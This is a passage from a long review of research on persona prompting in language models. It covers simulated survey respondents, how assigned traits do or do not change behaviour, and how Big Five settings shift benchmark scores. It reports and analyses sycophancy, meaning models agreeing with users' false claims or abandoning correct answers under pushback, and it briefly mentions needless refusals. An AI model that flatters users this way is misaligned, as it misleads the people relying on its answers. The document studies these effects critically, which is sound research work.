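Moon and colleagues used six to eight questions from each of three surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared the distribution of the model's answers with the public's using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. A lower distance means the model's answers were closer to the public's.

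| Persona | Llama: food and medicine | Llama: politics | Llama: AI | Mixtral: food and medicine | Mixtral: politics | Mixtral: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics as a short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Demographics as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Matched backstory | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
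| Backstory written for given demographics | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| One half of the real sample against the other | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama 3 70B, matched backstories were best on all three surveys. With Mixtral 8x22B, the short biography beat them on two of the three, so the paper's claim that Anthology consistently outperforms the other methods is too strong. The improvements are also smaller than the abstract suggests. It reports gains of up to 18% in matching the answers and 27% in consistency, but the paper later gives these percentages as the difference between matched and randomly assigned backstories. Compared with the better of the two plain formats, matched backstories reduced the distance between Llama's answers and the real ones by about 3% to 10%. That distance was still more than three times the distance between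 two halves of the real sample.

On the food and medicine survey, when random assignment gave Llama the story of someone unlike the respondent, its distance was 0.270, which is worse than with demographics and no story. Life stories helped when they fitted the rest of the prompt and hurt when they didn't. The novel experiment showed similar interactions, but the likely cause is easier to see here, because an unsuitable story can contradict the stated facts.

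### Why the stories helped in one experiment and hurt in the other

Models wrote the personal details in both experiments, but the methods differed. Li and colleagues asked post-trained models to invent a profile for someone of a given age, sex, race and state. Moon and colleagues let base models tell any story, then selected the stories that suited real respondents. Only the second method can correct a surplus of prosperous liberals among the stories, because it includes a selection step.

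The fourth row of the table supports this. In that test, the base models wrote a story for given demographics, much as Li's models did. On the political survey, these stories gave worse results than the short biography for both Llama (0.419 against 0.348) and Mixtral (0.378 against 0.359). Having a model write a story to fit given demographics therefore seems risky for political questions even without post-training, although Mixtral did best with these stories on the other two surveys.

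The metrics differ less than they appear to. Li and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. With two candidates, this distance is the gap in vote share, so if the real share is 52% and the simulated share is 60%, the distance is 0.08 and the score is 0.92. The choice of questions probably matters more. A biased choice of party directly affects votes, which depend heavily on party, but it might hardly show in answers about food additives, which depend on party much less.

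### Opinions that fit together too well

Even when the totals are right, the individual personas can be unrealistic. Most people's opinions are only loosely connected, so someone's view of climate policy is a poor predictor of their view of health care for veterans. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that personas are more consistent across issues than people are. They gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. The personas' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the respondents' answers, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in the respondents'.

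GPT-6.1 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, produced the most extreme result. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with one another. Even so, there is no sign that more capable models avoid the problem.

Adding a backstory can lower these correlations, but for the wrong reason. Random answering weakens every correlation, according to a standard formula:

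observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of answer A × reliability of answer B)

Reliability here is the correlation between the same people's answers to the same question at two different times. If two opinions have an underlying correlation of 0.6 and each answer has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.3. A simulated public can therefore show a realistic correlation even when its opinions are too closely linked, because answers that are too random lower the observed figure.

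Bang and colleagues tested for this on a survey that most respondents had taken twice, ten days apart. The table gives the personas' results as multiples of the human figure, so 1 is ideal. All rows include a correction that makes the totals within each party match those of real people. "Sharpened" means the researchers made each persona more consistent by making it favour its most likely answers.

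| Persona | Qwen: correlation across issues | Qwen: reliability | Gemma: correlation across issues | Gemma: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1.21 | 0.52 | 2.03 | 0.98 |
| Demographic, sharpened | 1.66 | 0.94 | 2.08 | 1.07 |
| Life story | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.95 | 0.98 |
| Life story, sharpened | 1.65 | 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Anthology | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Stable individual leanings | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.24 |

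On Qwen3.8-27B, life stories brought the correlation across issues almost exactly to the human level. Sharpening then raised it to 1.65, nearly the same as for sharpened personas without stories. The stories apparently made the answers noisier but didn't give the personas opinions that cut across party lines.

The size of this effect is less clear. Qwen's demographic personas were already only about half as reliable as people, and adding life stories lowered their reliability further. The life-story row also reflects whichever randomness setting scored best in earlier tests, which could account for some of the lost reliability. On Gemma 4, life stories changed almost nothing.

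Because of the noise, a simulation of a survey that asks the same people twice would show roughly double the opinion change that really occurred. Real respondents moved from one side of the scale to the other in 8.1% of cases over the ten days. Qwen's personas, with backstories or one of the other common remedies, did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases.

This objection applies less clearly to Anthology's original results. Its matched stories generally raised Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a persona's answers are with each other. Random answering would lower it. But Moon and colleagues kept each persona's earlier answers in the prompt, which makes it easier for the model to stay consistent.

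The last row of the table shows Bang and colleagues' own remedy. Each persona gets a random level of interest in politics, a set of values and, on some issues, views to the left or right of its party. These details stay fixed, so the persona can disagree with its party and still answer consistently. The improvement is partly expected, because the prompt states where the persona disagrees with its party. But adding hobbies and routines in the same format worked less well, so the improvement didn't come from the prompt's extra length. Personas, like digital twins, apparently need details relevant to the question.

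### One trait inside a full profile

Researchers often measure a trait's effect in a short prompt and then put that trait into a long profile. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found that most of the effect can disappear in the longer profile. They changed one attribute at a time, such as a high or low tolerance for risk, and recorded how the model's preference between two answers shifted. They then added the same statement to a complete, detailed profile or replaced one of the profile's fields with it.

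An attribute in the full profile kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. Zhou and colleagues measured effects in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. For example, a trait that alone raises the probability of an answer from 50% to 73% changes the log odds by 1. If 5% of that effect remains in the full profile, the trait raises the probability from 50% to only about 51%.

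Some loss is reasonable, since a detailed profile already implies much about someone's attitude to risk. The experiment cannot show whether the other details outweighed the trait or the model overlooked the statement in a longer prompt. These figures come only from base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the remaining effects were so small that rounding in the models' arithmetic could affect them. Serapio-García and colleagues found a smaller loss of this kind when they set all five traits at once.

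A strong response to a persona cue is not necessarily realistic. In a separate comparison with American survey data, Zhou and colleagues found that the version of a model that reacted more strongly to personas matched people less well in six of eight cases. Adjusting the confidence of the models' answers removed most of that disadvantage but could not correct the order of the groups. The models got the direction of differences between real groups right only 54% to 70% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, and two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time.

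## Whether an assigned personality changes behaviour or only questionnaire answers

A model told "you are agreeable" will usually rate itself as agreeable, but someone building a more accommodating negotiator or a more cautious trading agent needs the model's decisions to change too. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that persona prompts changed self-reports a great deal and behaviour hardly at all. Later experiments suggest that this finding does not hold in general. Personas do change decisions, but most reliably when they describe something closely related to the decision.

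### Detecting a persona from answers and from decisions

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-trained models, ranging from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They first checked, without personas, whether each model's questionnaire scores predicted its behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction human studies suggest, about what chance would give. The one clear exception was Qwen3 235B, where 82% of all links ran in the expected direction.

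They then wrote personas for two traits and paired each trait with a task. They paired agreeableness with a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user's opinion. The model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then got the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and the score was how often it switched. They paired self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals, with a card game that measures risk-taking. Self-regulation isn't a Big Five trait but is close to conscientiousness. The game has 32 face-down cards. Good cards add points, and a bad card subtracts points and ends the game. The model's answer is the number of cards it will turn over.

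Each persona consisted of three adjectives, such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", presented in one of three wordings. The first described the model as a character with these qualities, the second instructed it to match a first-person description, and the third instructed it to adopt the identity and keep strictly to it.

To compare the effects, Han and colleagues used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether its prompt contained the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in a score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β, where β is the score's regression coefficient. A multiplier of 1 means the score doesn't help predict whether the persona was present.

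| Persona | Score used to detect it | β across the three wordings | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.38 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

All three wordings changed the questionnaire answers as intended, but none consistently changed behaviour, though the largest coefficient for sycophancy, 0.32, was highly significant. The study compared an agreeable persona with the default model, which post-training has probably already made agreeable. Comparing high with low agreeableness would have given behaviour more room to change. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) made that comparison in 13 open models and found clear differences in sycophancy in some, but no difference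 or the opposite one in others.

*ActTraitBench* (2026) found a similar but less extreme gap. In 12 of 14 models, decisions matched the assigned persona less closely than self-reports did.

### Why a model that calls itself agreeable need not act so

The questionnaire is a much easier test than the moral dilemma because its statements often echo the words of the prompt. In the dilemma, the model has to work out what a compassionate person would do when a user disagrees, and the answer isn't obvious because someone can be kind and still stick to their view.

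The card game has a similar problem. Suppose 30 cards earn 10 points each and two cost 100 points. After k good cards, the expected gain from turning one more is:

(100 − 10k) ÷ (32 − k)

This is positive until k reaches 10, so the best plan is to turn ten cards. The game's instructions tell the model to maximise its points, and a "disciplined, goal-oriented" player might do that. But those adjectives don't indicate whether the model should turn more or fewer cards than it otherwise would.

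In people too, broad traits only weakly predict a specific behaviour, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). At a correlation of 0.20, we would expect someone two standard deviations above average in agreeableness to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in the behaviour. A small effect on one task is therefore fairly similar to what we see in people, but the huge effect on the questionnaire looks unusual.

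This follow-up, by most of the same researchers, compared the Big Five with questions about the specific task, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully. Across 11 models, these stated intentions and attitudes correlated at 0.40 on average with later behaviour in the same conversation, on tasks measuring risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The best Big Five correlations on those tasks were 0.06 to 0.07.

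The comparison favoured the specific questions because they worked partly as instructions. The questions came in opposite versions, for example one about a cautious policy and one about a bold policy, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated. When the behavioural task came in a separate conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty.

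Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 character descriptions from PersonaHub. Self-reports became more stable between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but the descriptions did not create a link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lacked one. Few of these descriptions would have worked as trait prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about Big Five cues.

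Models' self-descriptions also fail to match their behaviour on a questionnaire designed for language models, so the Big Five being a model of human personality is not the whole explanation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) started from 300 statements about habits that matter in a chatbot, such as flattery and needless refusals. Self-description matched behaviour for only one factor, verbosity.

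Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible mechanism in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity, a technique called activation steering, instead of changing the prompt. This let them apply exactly the same change while the model filled in a questionnaire and while it played a risk game.

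Patterns derived from descriptions of personality, whether about risk or the Big Five, clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. Patterns derived from the model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on self-reports. Combining the two kinds moved reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of the combinations the researchers tried.

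These models, then, rely on largely separate internal patterns to describe themselves as risk-takers and to take risks. But all four were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model that reasons before answering might work out what a cautious person would do and then do it, but Han and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

### Decisions that do change

Some of the best evidence that personas affect behaviour comes from a study of risk. In Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, agents running on Llama 3.3 70B chose repeatedly among locations numbered 1 to 9. The reward was the square of the location's number, from 1 to 81 points. Higher-numbered locations also carried a greater chance of a predator attack, which made the agent lose 10 points. Agents had to learn the danger from experience over 120 rounds.

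The main personas stated an attitude to risk and an intention. Agents with the boldest persona chose location 7.2 on average when playing alone, compared with 4.5 for the neutral persona and 3.1 for the cautious one. That is a large change in behaviour from a sentence or two, but telling a model that it leans "toward the bolder option" is close to telling it what to do.

A pilot compared these personas with Big Five statements and with direct labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". To summarise each agent's choices, Okada and colleagues fitted a model in which the value of a location is:

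value = chance of safety × reward^θ − chance of attack × 10^θ

The exponent θ is the agent's risk preference. At θ = 1 the agent follows the average payoff. It avoids risk below 1 and seeks risk above 1. When θ is 0.07, a reward of 81 points counts for only 1.4 times as much as a reward of 1 point, so the agent has little reason to go near the predator. When θ is 0.92, the larger reward counts for 57 times as much. Two other parameters, α and γ, describe learning. α is how strongly an outcome changes the agent's estimate of the danger, and γ is how far that change spreads to other locations.

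| Persona statements | Rank correlation between persona level and θ | Range of θ | Range of α | Range of γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 0.88 | 0.07–0.92 | 0.59–1.00 | 0.00–0.74 |
| Direct label | 0.93 | 0.00–1.35 | 0.20–0.95 | 0.00–0.70 |
| Attitude and intention | 0.92 | 0.00–1.34 | 0.10–0.73 | 0.00–0.70 |

The Big Five statements covered about two-thirds of the range of the other two and never produced an agent that sought risk. But they put the agents in nearly the right order, which suggests that trait prompts change more than self-descriptions. The pilot used one model and ten agents per level, so the exact ranges are uncertain.

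Okada and colleagues also reject the Big Five statements because these shifted the two learning parameters, which a persona about risk should not affect. But in their own figures, the learning parameters shifted under all three methods, and α shifted least with the Big Five. Some of this movement is probably an artefact of the fitting. In a larger test of the attitude-and-intention personas, agents with the two most cautious personas stayed at location 1 in every round, so their choices contain no information about how they learn.

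The wording of a persona also didn't reliably predict how much risk the agents took. Okada and colleagues' cautious persona tells the agent to pick the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly. Taken literally, that is a risk preference of 1, but the agents' choices implied 0.33.

Trait prompts are more likely to change behaviour in games of cooperation, because a trait such as agreeableness almost specifies the move. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which agreeable personalities led GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate in a repeated version of the game. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), the Big Five scores assigned to Gemini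 2.0 Flash agents correlated with how they played a cooperation game, in ways that partly matched human players. Neuroticism was an exception, as neurotic people often switched strategy while neurotic agents moved away from the other players.

A related skill is recognising what a given character would decide. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 11 invented characters with different Big Five profiles and 1,000 memories each. A model received a character's occupation, some relevant memories and a situation, and had to pick that character's response from four options. The other three came from different characters in the same situation, so the options could differ mainly in manner. In one case, all four characters file the same complaint, and the right answer is the one who does so briefly and alone.

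The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose correctly 64.9% of the time with the character's memories and 77.7% when it also had the character's personality profile. Guessing would give 25%. Unlike in the novel experiment, adding a trait profile to a life history helped, but experts had judged the right answers against that same profile, so it gave the model something close to the grading criteria.

Without the profile, 16 models averaged 57.9% accuracy for the highly conscientious character and 28.1% for the one low in conscientiousness. Human raters had similar trouble recognising low conscientiousness in the GPT-3.5 essays described earlier. Post-training may make careless characters harder for models to play and to predict.

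### From a personality to a life story and back

Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, suggest that the personality illusion may come from thin prompts, since Han and colleagues described each persona in a single sentence. They used much longer prompts, based on real people, and measured how much of the personality survived in what the model wrote. The test is a round trip:

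1. The researchers took the questionnaire answers of 290 people. The main questionnaire was HEXACO, which has 60 items and covers six traits, including one that the Big Five lacks, honesty-humility.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers, plus some facts from their recorded conversations, into a portrait of about 1,000 words.
3. GPT-4.1 played the person in the portrait and told their life story in a 24-part interview.
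4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and filled in the questionnaire as it thought that person would.

The recovered scores correlated with the originals at 0.750 on average, ranging from 0.682 for conscientiousness to 0.825 for extraversion. For comparison, when people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, the typical correlation is 0.887. Scoring the portraits directly gave a correlation of 0.882, so most of the loss occurred when GPT-4.1 turned them into stories. Results were similar when other models did the writing or the scoring.

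A search of 2.3 million words of interviews found no close matches to questionnaire items, so the scorer was not simply spotting copied items. In another check, two independent models had to match each story to one of five portraits with all biographical details removed. They chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This is good evidence that trait cues can shape thousands of words of text, but not that the stories are faithful to the people. Suppose a portrait describes a very sociable man, and the model writes that he ran the village karaoke night for ten years. The scorer will correctly mark him as an extravert, even if the real man has never sung in public and mostly shows his extraversion by talking through meetings. The score from the story can match his original score even though the event, the voice and the way the trait shows are all wrong.

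Personality is also easier to infer from these stories than it would be from real writing. Wigler and colleagues cite studies that inferred personality from people's own words with correlations of 0.37 to 0.53. They warn against a direct comparison, because their stories were written to express a personality and ordinary text isn't. That difference is also a reason to doubt that the stories are realistic, since personality should be about as hard to infer from a faithful imitation of someone's writing as from the original. In Sawant's experiment, imitations of bloggers also showed more of the listed traits than the bloggers' real posts did.

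Correlation also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. Without a portrait, models told stories about almost perfectly honest and conscientious people. In the main test, this default made honesty-humility scores 1.78 points too high on a five-point scale, and the portraits reduced that error by only 1.41 points.

The closest thing to a test of fidelity compared the stories with real conversations from 248 of the participants. Three models rated both for ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability. The ratings of a person's story and conversations correlated significantly for nine features, but the average correlation was only 0.184, so the story ratings explain about 3% of the variation in the conversation ratings.

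That figure is hard to interpret. The conversations lasted three minutes each and the raters agreed only moderately about them, which would lower the correlation, but the portraits contained facts taken from these conversations, which might have raised it. People also show different sides of themselves when telling their life story and when chatting with a stranger.

This experiment measured writing, not decisions, so it can't show whether richer portraits would have changed Han and colleagues' results. Giving the same long portraits to models playing the card game would be a direct test.

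### What role and style do to a trait

The impression a trait prompt produces can also depend on what else the prompt contains. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* tested every combination of personality (high in one Big Five trait, or unstated), role (chat partner, salesperson in an electronics shop, or customer there) and style (emotional, rational or unspecified). GPT-5.2 wrote 20 ten-turn dialogues for each of the 54 combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the personality that came across, and no people checked its ratings.

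The table shows roughly what share of the variation in each trait's ratings came from each cue in the English dialogues. The last column shows the interaction between trait and role.

| Trait rated | Trait prompt | Role | Style | Trait × role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | 14% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | 2% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | 2% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | 2% |
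| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Style instructions that never mentioned conscientiousness or agreeableness changed how conscientious and agreeable the model seemed much more than prompts that named those traits. A rational style made the model seem more conscientious, and an emotional style made it seem more agreeable but less emotionally stable. The model already seemed conscientious and agreeable by default, so trait prompts could add little, while style instructions could lower the ratings as well as raise them.

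Role affected openness most, perhaps because selling a washing machine gives an agent little chance to show imagination. In the salesperson role, all personalities except neuroticism had similar overall profiles. Neuroticism was apparent almost regardless of the other cues. In casual chat, every neurotic agent received the maximum rating whatever its style, which is a sign of caricature more than of precise control.

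The two judges that rated the English dialogues agreed well on neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) but much less on agreeableness (0.50). Results for Japanese dialogues were mostly similar, but an emotional style with no stated personality made the model seem considerably more neurotic in English than in Japanese.

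## How high and low Big Five settings change test scores and sycophancy

A trait prompt gives a model no information about chemistry, so it shouldn't change the answer to a chemistry question. Tests with an answer key can therefore reveal side effects of setting a personality. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with each Big Five trait set high, medium or low. Most settings lowered the larger models' scores only slightly, but low conscientiousness cut GPT-4.1's score on a general knowledge exam from 84.6% to 67.8%. This drop is weaker evidence about personality than it seems, because the prompt came close to telling the model to be careless, and nearly all of the loss disappeared when the same words appeared alongside other traits.

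### Scores with high and low conscientiousness

The prompts use the adjective lists of Serapio-García and colleagues. The high and low settings put "extremely" before every adjective, and the medium setting describes the model as neither an adjective nor its opposite. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. TruthfulQA is a set of questions on topics many people hold false beliefs about. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

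| Model | MMLU: no persona | MMLU: high | MMLU: low | TruthfulQA: no persona | TruthfulQA: high | TruthfulQA: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 67.8 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8 | 76.5 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5 | 61.6 | 58.9 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 50.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.0 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 72.9 |

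Telling a model to be highly conscientious, meaning thorough and hardworking, didn't raise any model's MMLU score. Almost all of the gap between the high and low settings comes from the drop in scores at the low setting, mostly in two models. Fitz and colleagues call the effect of low conscientiousness catastrophic, which fits GPT-4.1 and perhaps Llama 3 70B, but DeepSeek-V3 lost only 1.1 points on MMLU.

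Other traits had smaller but fairly consistent effects on TruthfulQA. High extraversion lowered all five models' scores by 3 to 9 points, while setting all five traits to medium raised them by 2 to 12 points. The test often pairs a cautious correct answer with a catchy wrong one, which may put a bold persona at a disadvantage.

### What a Cohen's d of 1.78 means

Fitz and colleagues summarise the gap between high and low conscientiousness with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores around them:

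d = (average with high setting − average with low setting) ÷ pooled standard deviation

They calculate a Cohen's d of (0.846 − 0.700) ÷ 0.082 = 1.78 for MMLU and report 2.16 for TruthfulQA. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.78 means that a randomly chosen run with the high setting would score higher than a randomly chosen run with the low setting about 90% of the time.

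A table in the same paper gives different MMLU averages, 0.862 and 0.822, which make d only 0.95 and lower the 90% to about 75%. The table's figure for TruthfulQA, 2.10, is close to the one in the text. Fitz and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the MMLU d of 1.78 is best treated with caution.

A small loss can also produce a large d. In psychology the spread in scores is usually between people, but here it comes from repeated sampling and from rewording the prompt (in a poetic or childlike tone, for example, or with the adjectives in another order). When scores barely vary across wordings and samples, even a small drop gives a large d. On one set of biology questions, a drop of 2.6 points has a d of 1.22, while on a test of moral reasoning a drop of 4.8 points has a d of 0.44. Testing different wordings makes it unlikely that the effect depends on one phrase, but the loss in percentage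 points is more useful for deciding whether to use a trait prompt.

### Personality or an instruction to be careless

Several of the ten adjectives in the low-conscientiousness prompt are near-synonyms for careless, and the prompt tells the model to match them in its responses, so a model that gets questions wrong is arguably following its instructions well. A person low in conscientiousness may have an untidy desk and miss deadlines, but will still usually pick the right answer to a question they know.

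However, the model doesn't act out every adjective in its prompt. The low-openness prompt includes words that describe the model as unintelligent, but GPT-4.1 still scored 84.2% on MMLU with it, almost the same as with no persona.

The best evidence comes from two prompts that combine traits, both of which include the low-conscientiousness adjectives. The table shows GPT-4.1's results. The second column gives the model's conscientiousness score, from 1 to 5, based on its own questionnaire answers.

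| Prompt | Self-rated conscientiousness | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.05 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| Low conscientiousness | 1.10 | 67.8 | 44.4 |
| With low agreeableness and high neuroticism | 2.07 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
| With low agreeableness and high extraversion | 1.17 | 83.7 | 74.2 |

Self-reports and behaviour again didn't match in the last row, where the model's self-reported conscientiousness was almost exactly as low as in the second row but its MMLU score was 16 points higher. A low level of the trait, at least as the questionnaire measures it, therefore can't be enough to cause the loss.

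The interaction is also large. Alone, low conscientiousness lowers GPT-4.1's MMLU score by 16.8 points, low agreeableness by 0.8 and high extraversion by 0.1. If these effects added up, the prompt in the last row would score 66.9. It scores 83.7, so the interaction is +16.8 points, which cancels the whole loss from low conscientiousness. In the novel experiment, by contrast, adding a profile to useful cues made the output worse.

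One possible reason is that when a prompt describes only carelessness, a model can act it out on a multiple-choice exam only by giving wrong answers. A character who is also hostile or overbearing can be careless and still answer some chemistry questions correctly. Llama 3 70B also recovered, but only partly, from 69.8% to about 75%, and Llama 3 8B showed no clear pattern. Testing two more prompts would help settle the question: a plain instruction to make careless mistakes, with no personality, and a description of a disorganised person that leaves out the quality of their work.

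### Safety tests

Fitz and colleagues also used ETHICS, a set of five tests of moral judgement. Low conscientiousness lowered the score by an average of 11 points across all five models and tests, and low agreeableness lowered it by 13. The drop from low conscientiousness was concentrated in the two models that also lost the most on MMLU. The drop from low agreeableness was spread more evenly across the models, and the same setting lowered MMLU scores by only 4 points on average.

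Fitz and colleagues conclude that personality affects safety largely independently of capability. But some of the low-agreeableness adjectives are about morals, so a model answering in character would probably give bad moral judgements. With low agreeableness, the five models averaged 41% on the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, where guessing would score about 50%. Worse moral reasoning alone would move scores towards 50%, so a score below that suggests the models often recognised the right answer and chose the other one, unless the scoring program couldn't read many of their replies. This could matter a great deal if a model also acted on such a role, but the test consists only of questions.

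The paper also counts WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, among the safety measures that low conscientiousness made worse. WMDP scores fell by about 8 points on average, similar to the drop on MMLU. A model that gives fewer right answers about dangerous subjects is, if anything, less dangerous, so this drop is better read as a loss of accuracy than of safety.

### Which traits make a model agree with the user

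Han and colleagues compared agreeable personas with default models and found no consistent effect on sycophancy, although agreeableness is the obvious trait to suspect. *The Alignment Floor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, not the team behind the novel experiment) tested all five traits. A user confidently stated a false claim from TruthfulQA, and the researchers recorded whether the model agreed with the claim or corrected it.

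Amazon's Nova Lite agreed with 30% of the claims when it had no persona. The extraversion prompt raised this by 20 percentage points, openness and neuroticism by 15 each, conscientiousness by 10 and agreeableness by 5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 15% of the claims under every prompt except neuroticism, which raised it to 20%. Zhang and colleagues call such a stable level an "alignment floor" and attribute it to stronger alignment training, but this is a guess because the comparison covers only two models, which differ in many other ways.

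The ranking of the traits is also very uncertain, because each percentage comes from only 20 claims. Nova agreed with 6 of them at baseline, 7 with the agreeable persona and 10 with the extraverted one. If the persona had no effect, a difference as large as the one for extraversion would arise about 17% of the time (p = 0.17). Zhang and colleagues reply that the overall pattern matters more, because all five personas raised agreement in Nova and five coin flips would all come up heads only 3.1% of the time. But the five comparisons share one baseline, so they are not independent. If personas made no difference, the baseline would still be the lowest of the six figures about one time in six.

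Some of the prompts also fit their traits poorly. The extraversion prompt is mostly about being bold and preferring action to deliberation, and doesn't mention enjoying company. The neuroticism prompt is mostly about being cautious, and Nova's questionnaire score for neuroticism fell from 2 to 1 under it. Nova agreed with only 1 of the 20 under a further persona, the Skeptic, which included an instruction not to accept claims at face value. As with carelessness, the effect was clearest when the prompt more or less described the behaviour itself.

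Fitz and colleagues ran a related test on many more questions, though they didn't use it to rank the traits. They counted how often the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after the user rejected it. The table compares the two experiments, with all changes in percentage points relative to no persona.

| High setting | Nova Lite: agrees with false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6: agrees with false claim | Five-model average: changes its answer | Models that changed more often / less often |
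|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +20 | 0 | +0.4 | 3 / 2 |
| Openness | +15 | 0 | +4.1 | 3 / 2 |
| Neuroticism | +15 | +5 | −9.7 | 0 / 5 |
| Conscientiousness | +10 | 0 | −4.6 | 1 / 4 |
| Agreeableness | +5 | 0 | +1.6 | 2 / 3 |

Extraversion made Llama 3 70B change its answer 13 points more often and DeepSeek-V3 14 points less often. High neuroticism made all five models change their answers less often, the opposite of its effect on Nova. The two tests measure somewhat different things, and a model should change its answer when the first one was wrong. Still, these figures don't support the idea that extraversion is generally the riskiest trait.

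Agreeableness has a much larger effect when set low than when set high. The low setting reduced answer-changing in all five models, by 36 points on average. The models are probably agreeable by default, so a study that tests only high settings will tend to underestimate the trait's effect.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a persona's effect on one model predicts its effect on the other. Across 35 combinations of persona and task, the rank correlation was 0.006. This is weak evidence, because Claude's sycophancy hardly varied and both models solved every maths problem, which left few real effects to correlate. The disagreements among the five models in the larger experiment are better evidence that a prompt's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

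### Prompting compared with training

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to set a trait: prompting and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used the Thinking and Feeling types from the Myers-Briggs scheme, not the Big Five. The prompts told the model to decide either by logic and consistency or by empathy and personal values, and to do so silently while following the required output format.

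The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science.

| Model | Thinking prompt | Feeling prompt | Thinking training | Feeling training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −3.70 | −5.65 | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.95 | −2.00 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.85 | −1.35 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Personality prompts lowered the score in all six cases. Since opposite personalities had similar effects, much of the drop probably comes from the extra instruction in the prompt. Badly formatted answers may also account for some of it, because the scoring program counted any reply it couldn't read as wrong. A control prompt of the same length on an irrelevant topic would have been useful.

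The comparison also favours training because training changed the models less than prompting did, at least as measured by a questionnaire. Llama 3.2 3B chose the Feeling option 63% of the time at baseline. The two prompts moved this to 94% and 9%, while training moved it only to 83% and 39%.

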